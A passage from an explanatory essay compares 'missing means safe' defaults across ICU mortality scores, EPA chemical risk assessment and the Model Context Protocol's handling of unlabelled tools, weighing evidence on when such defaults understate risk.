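Defenders of the rule reply that a missing value is itself informative. *Comparison of Pediatric Scoring Systems for Mortality in Septic Patients* gives the example of lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. A doctor may not order the test because the child doesn't seem ill enough to need it.

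The data partly support this. In the Swedish study, missing values were more common among survivors. Among the ventilated patients, 27.3 per cent of those with an incomplete score died, compared with 36.5 per cent of those with a complete one. The Swedish researchers also deleted values from complete records, and the predictions were worse than for records where the same values were already missing. This is consistent with doctors tending to skip tests whose results would have been normal. But although the Swedish patients with missing values were healthier than the others, they died more often than the score predicted.

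The simulation with ventilated patients is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears, because it tested the rule under conditions that were unusually bad for it. The researchers took complete records, deleted some SOFA values and compared four ways of handling the gaps. When 40 per cent of the records had gaps, filling them with zeros made the link between the score and death look weaker than it was. However, the simulation deleted values more often from patients who had died or, in another version, from those with high scores. In the real records, the patients with gaps died less often.

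Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the rest of the record, did best in that simulation. But *Predictive Validity of Daily Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* found that multiple imputation was worse than its main method at telling patients who would die from those who would survive. The main method carried the last measurement forward and otherwise assumed a normal value.

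The two results can both be right, because a score can rank patients well while underestimating everyone's risk. Halving every patient's estimated risk leaves the ranking unchanged, but moves a patient from 20 per cent to 10, below a threshold of 15. In the Swedish data, the score ranked patients better with two values missing than with none missing, but its predicted death rate with two missing was too low. A safety filter with a fixed threshold needs accurate risk estimates as well as an accurate ranking.

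Multiple imputation also has a practical limit as a replacement for the rule. The version in the simulation used each patient's survival or death to help fill in missing values. Researchers can do that with old records, but a doctor at the bedside can't because the outcome isn't known yet.

The usual rule of counting a missing value as normal is defensible only if the value is missing because the patient was well. *Evaluating the Validity of Multiple Imputation for Missing Physiological Data* examined 230,955 records from American trauma patients. Breathing rate was missing for 50 per cent of those who died in the emergency department, but for only 7 per cent of those who went on to an ordinary ward. The coma score was missing for 46 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Perhaps staff had no time to record these values for dying patients. Under the usual rule, about half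 of the patients who died in the emergency department would be counted as breathing normally.

Young children have little blood to spare for tests, according to the study of septic children, so even a very sick child may be missing test results. Hospitals with little money may be unable to run the tests at all. Yet *Performance of Critical Care Prognostic Scoring Systems in Low and Middle-Income Countries* found that seven of the 17 studies that mentioned missing values had replaced at least some of them with normal values.

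Some researchers now choose the default according to why the data are missing. The registry comparison kept the APACHE II rule for Dutch hospitals, assuming that clinicians there had considered the missing values normal. It used multiple imputation for a network of hospitals in Asia and Africa, where a lack of resources might explain the gaps. *Prediction of Risk of Death in Severely Injured Patients* describes a trauma score that treats a missing value as normal unless something else in the record suggests otherwise. Clinicians proposed substitutes for the missing measurements, and the researchers checked them against patients who had both.

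The word "conservative" can describe errors in opposite directions. *Acute Kidney Injury and Length of ICU Stay in Diabetic Ketoacidosis* scored unmeasured organs as normal, acknowledged that this probably understates how ill the patients were, and called the error a "conservative bias". A conservative safety critic, by contrast, overestimates danger.

### Untested chemicals

Chemical regulation has had a similar default, although it is an assessment rule rather than the output of a learned model. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) reviewed how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses health risks. When the EPA had too little data to estimate how strongly a chemical causes cancer, it assigned no number, and its calculations implicitly treated the chemical as posing no cancer risk. The National Research Council called this a missing default because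 the agency followed it in practice but did not state it in its guidelines.

For other illnesses, the procedure became stricter as data became scarcer, but only up to a point. The EPA divides a dose from a study, often on animals, by uncertainty factors to get a daily dose that should be safe for people. For example, a study dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight divided by a combined factor of 3,000 gives 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. If gaps in the data called for a combined factor above 3,000, the agency did not set a safe dose, so the chemicals with the largest gaps in their data had no such limit.

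The effect was widespread because the vast majority of chemicals in production lacked at least one of these values. Suppose a factory uses a solvent that gives one in 10,000 exposed people cancer, and replaces it with an untested one. The estimated cancer risk falls to zero, whatever the new solvent's actual risk. At polluted sites in the government's Superfund clean-up programme, a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals tended to determine the estimated risk, and the others did not affect decisions. The National Research Council argues that the default distorted decisions, but does not trace particular illnesses to that default. Harm to health is a reasonable inference from this argument, but the size of the harm is unknown.

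A low default also affects incentives to collect data. A manufacturer whose untested chemical counts as harmless gains little from testing it and may lose a lot. A high default would give it a reason to produce evidence, much as fail-safe defaults in computer security give someone wrongly locked out a reason to complain. In intensive care, though, the low default happens to encourage measurement, because a unit with many missing values looks worse.

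The National Research Council did not recommend treating every untested chemical as highly toxic. It proposed starting from the range of toxicity found among tested chemicals, including the share that turned out to be harmless. Suppose that at some level of exposure, half of the tested chemicals pose no cancer risk, 40 per cent pose a risk of 1 in 100,000, and 10 per cent pose a risk of 1 in 1,000. The average risk is

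$$0.4 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.000104$$

or about 1 in 10,000. An untested chemical would start with this whole range of possibilities instead of a zero. Information about its structure, short-term tests and similar substances would then narrow the range. Some neural networks revert to an average of their training data on unfamiliar inputs, but here the regulator would choose the average openly and report the uncertainty around it.

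The National Research Council acknowledged that laboratories may have picked chemicals for long-term testing because they already looked dangerous, in which case the proposal's average overstates the risk of the rest. Data were also too scarce for many other kinds of harm, such as damage to the developing brain. The full system would take 10 to 20 years to build.

AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the EPA put online default values it uses for new chemicals when specific information is missing, such as how much of a chemical remains in factory equipment before cleaning. These values are for estimating how much of a chemical escapes or reaches workers, not how toxic it is.

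The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools such as databases and file systems, has an explicit high default for risk. A tool's developer can label it as read-only or non-destructive. Under the protocol's 2025 specification, programs should assume that a tool without these labels may change data, possibly destructively. A program can then ask the user for confirmation before running the tool. But the labels are only hints from the developer, so the default doesn't protect against false ones.
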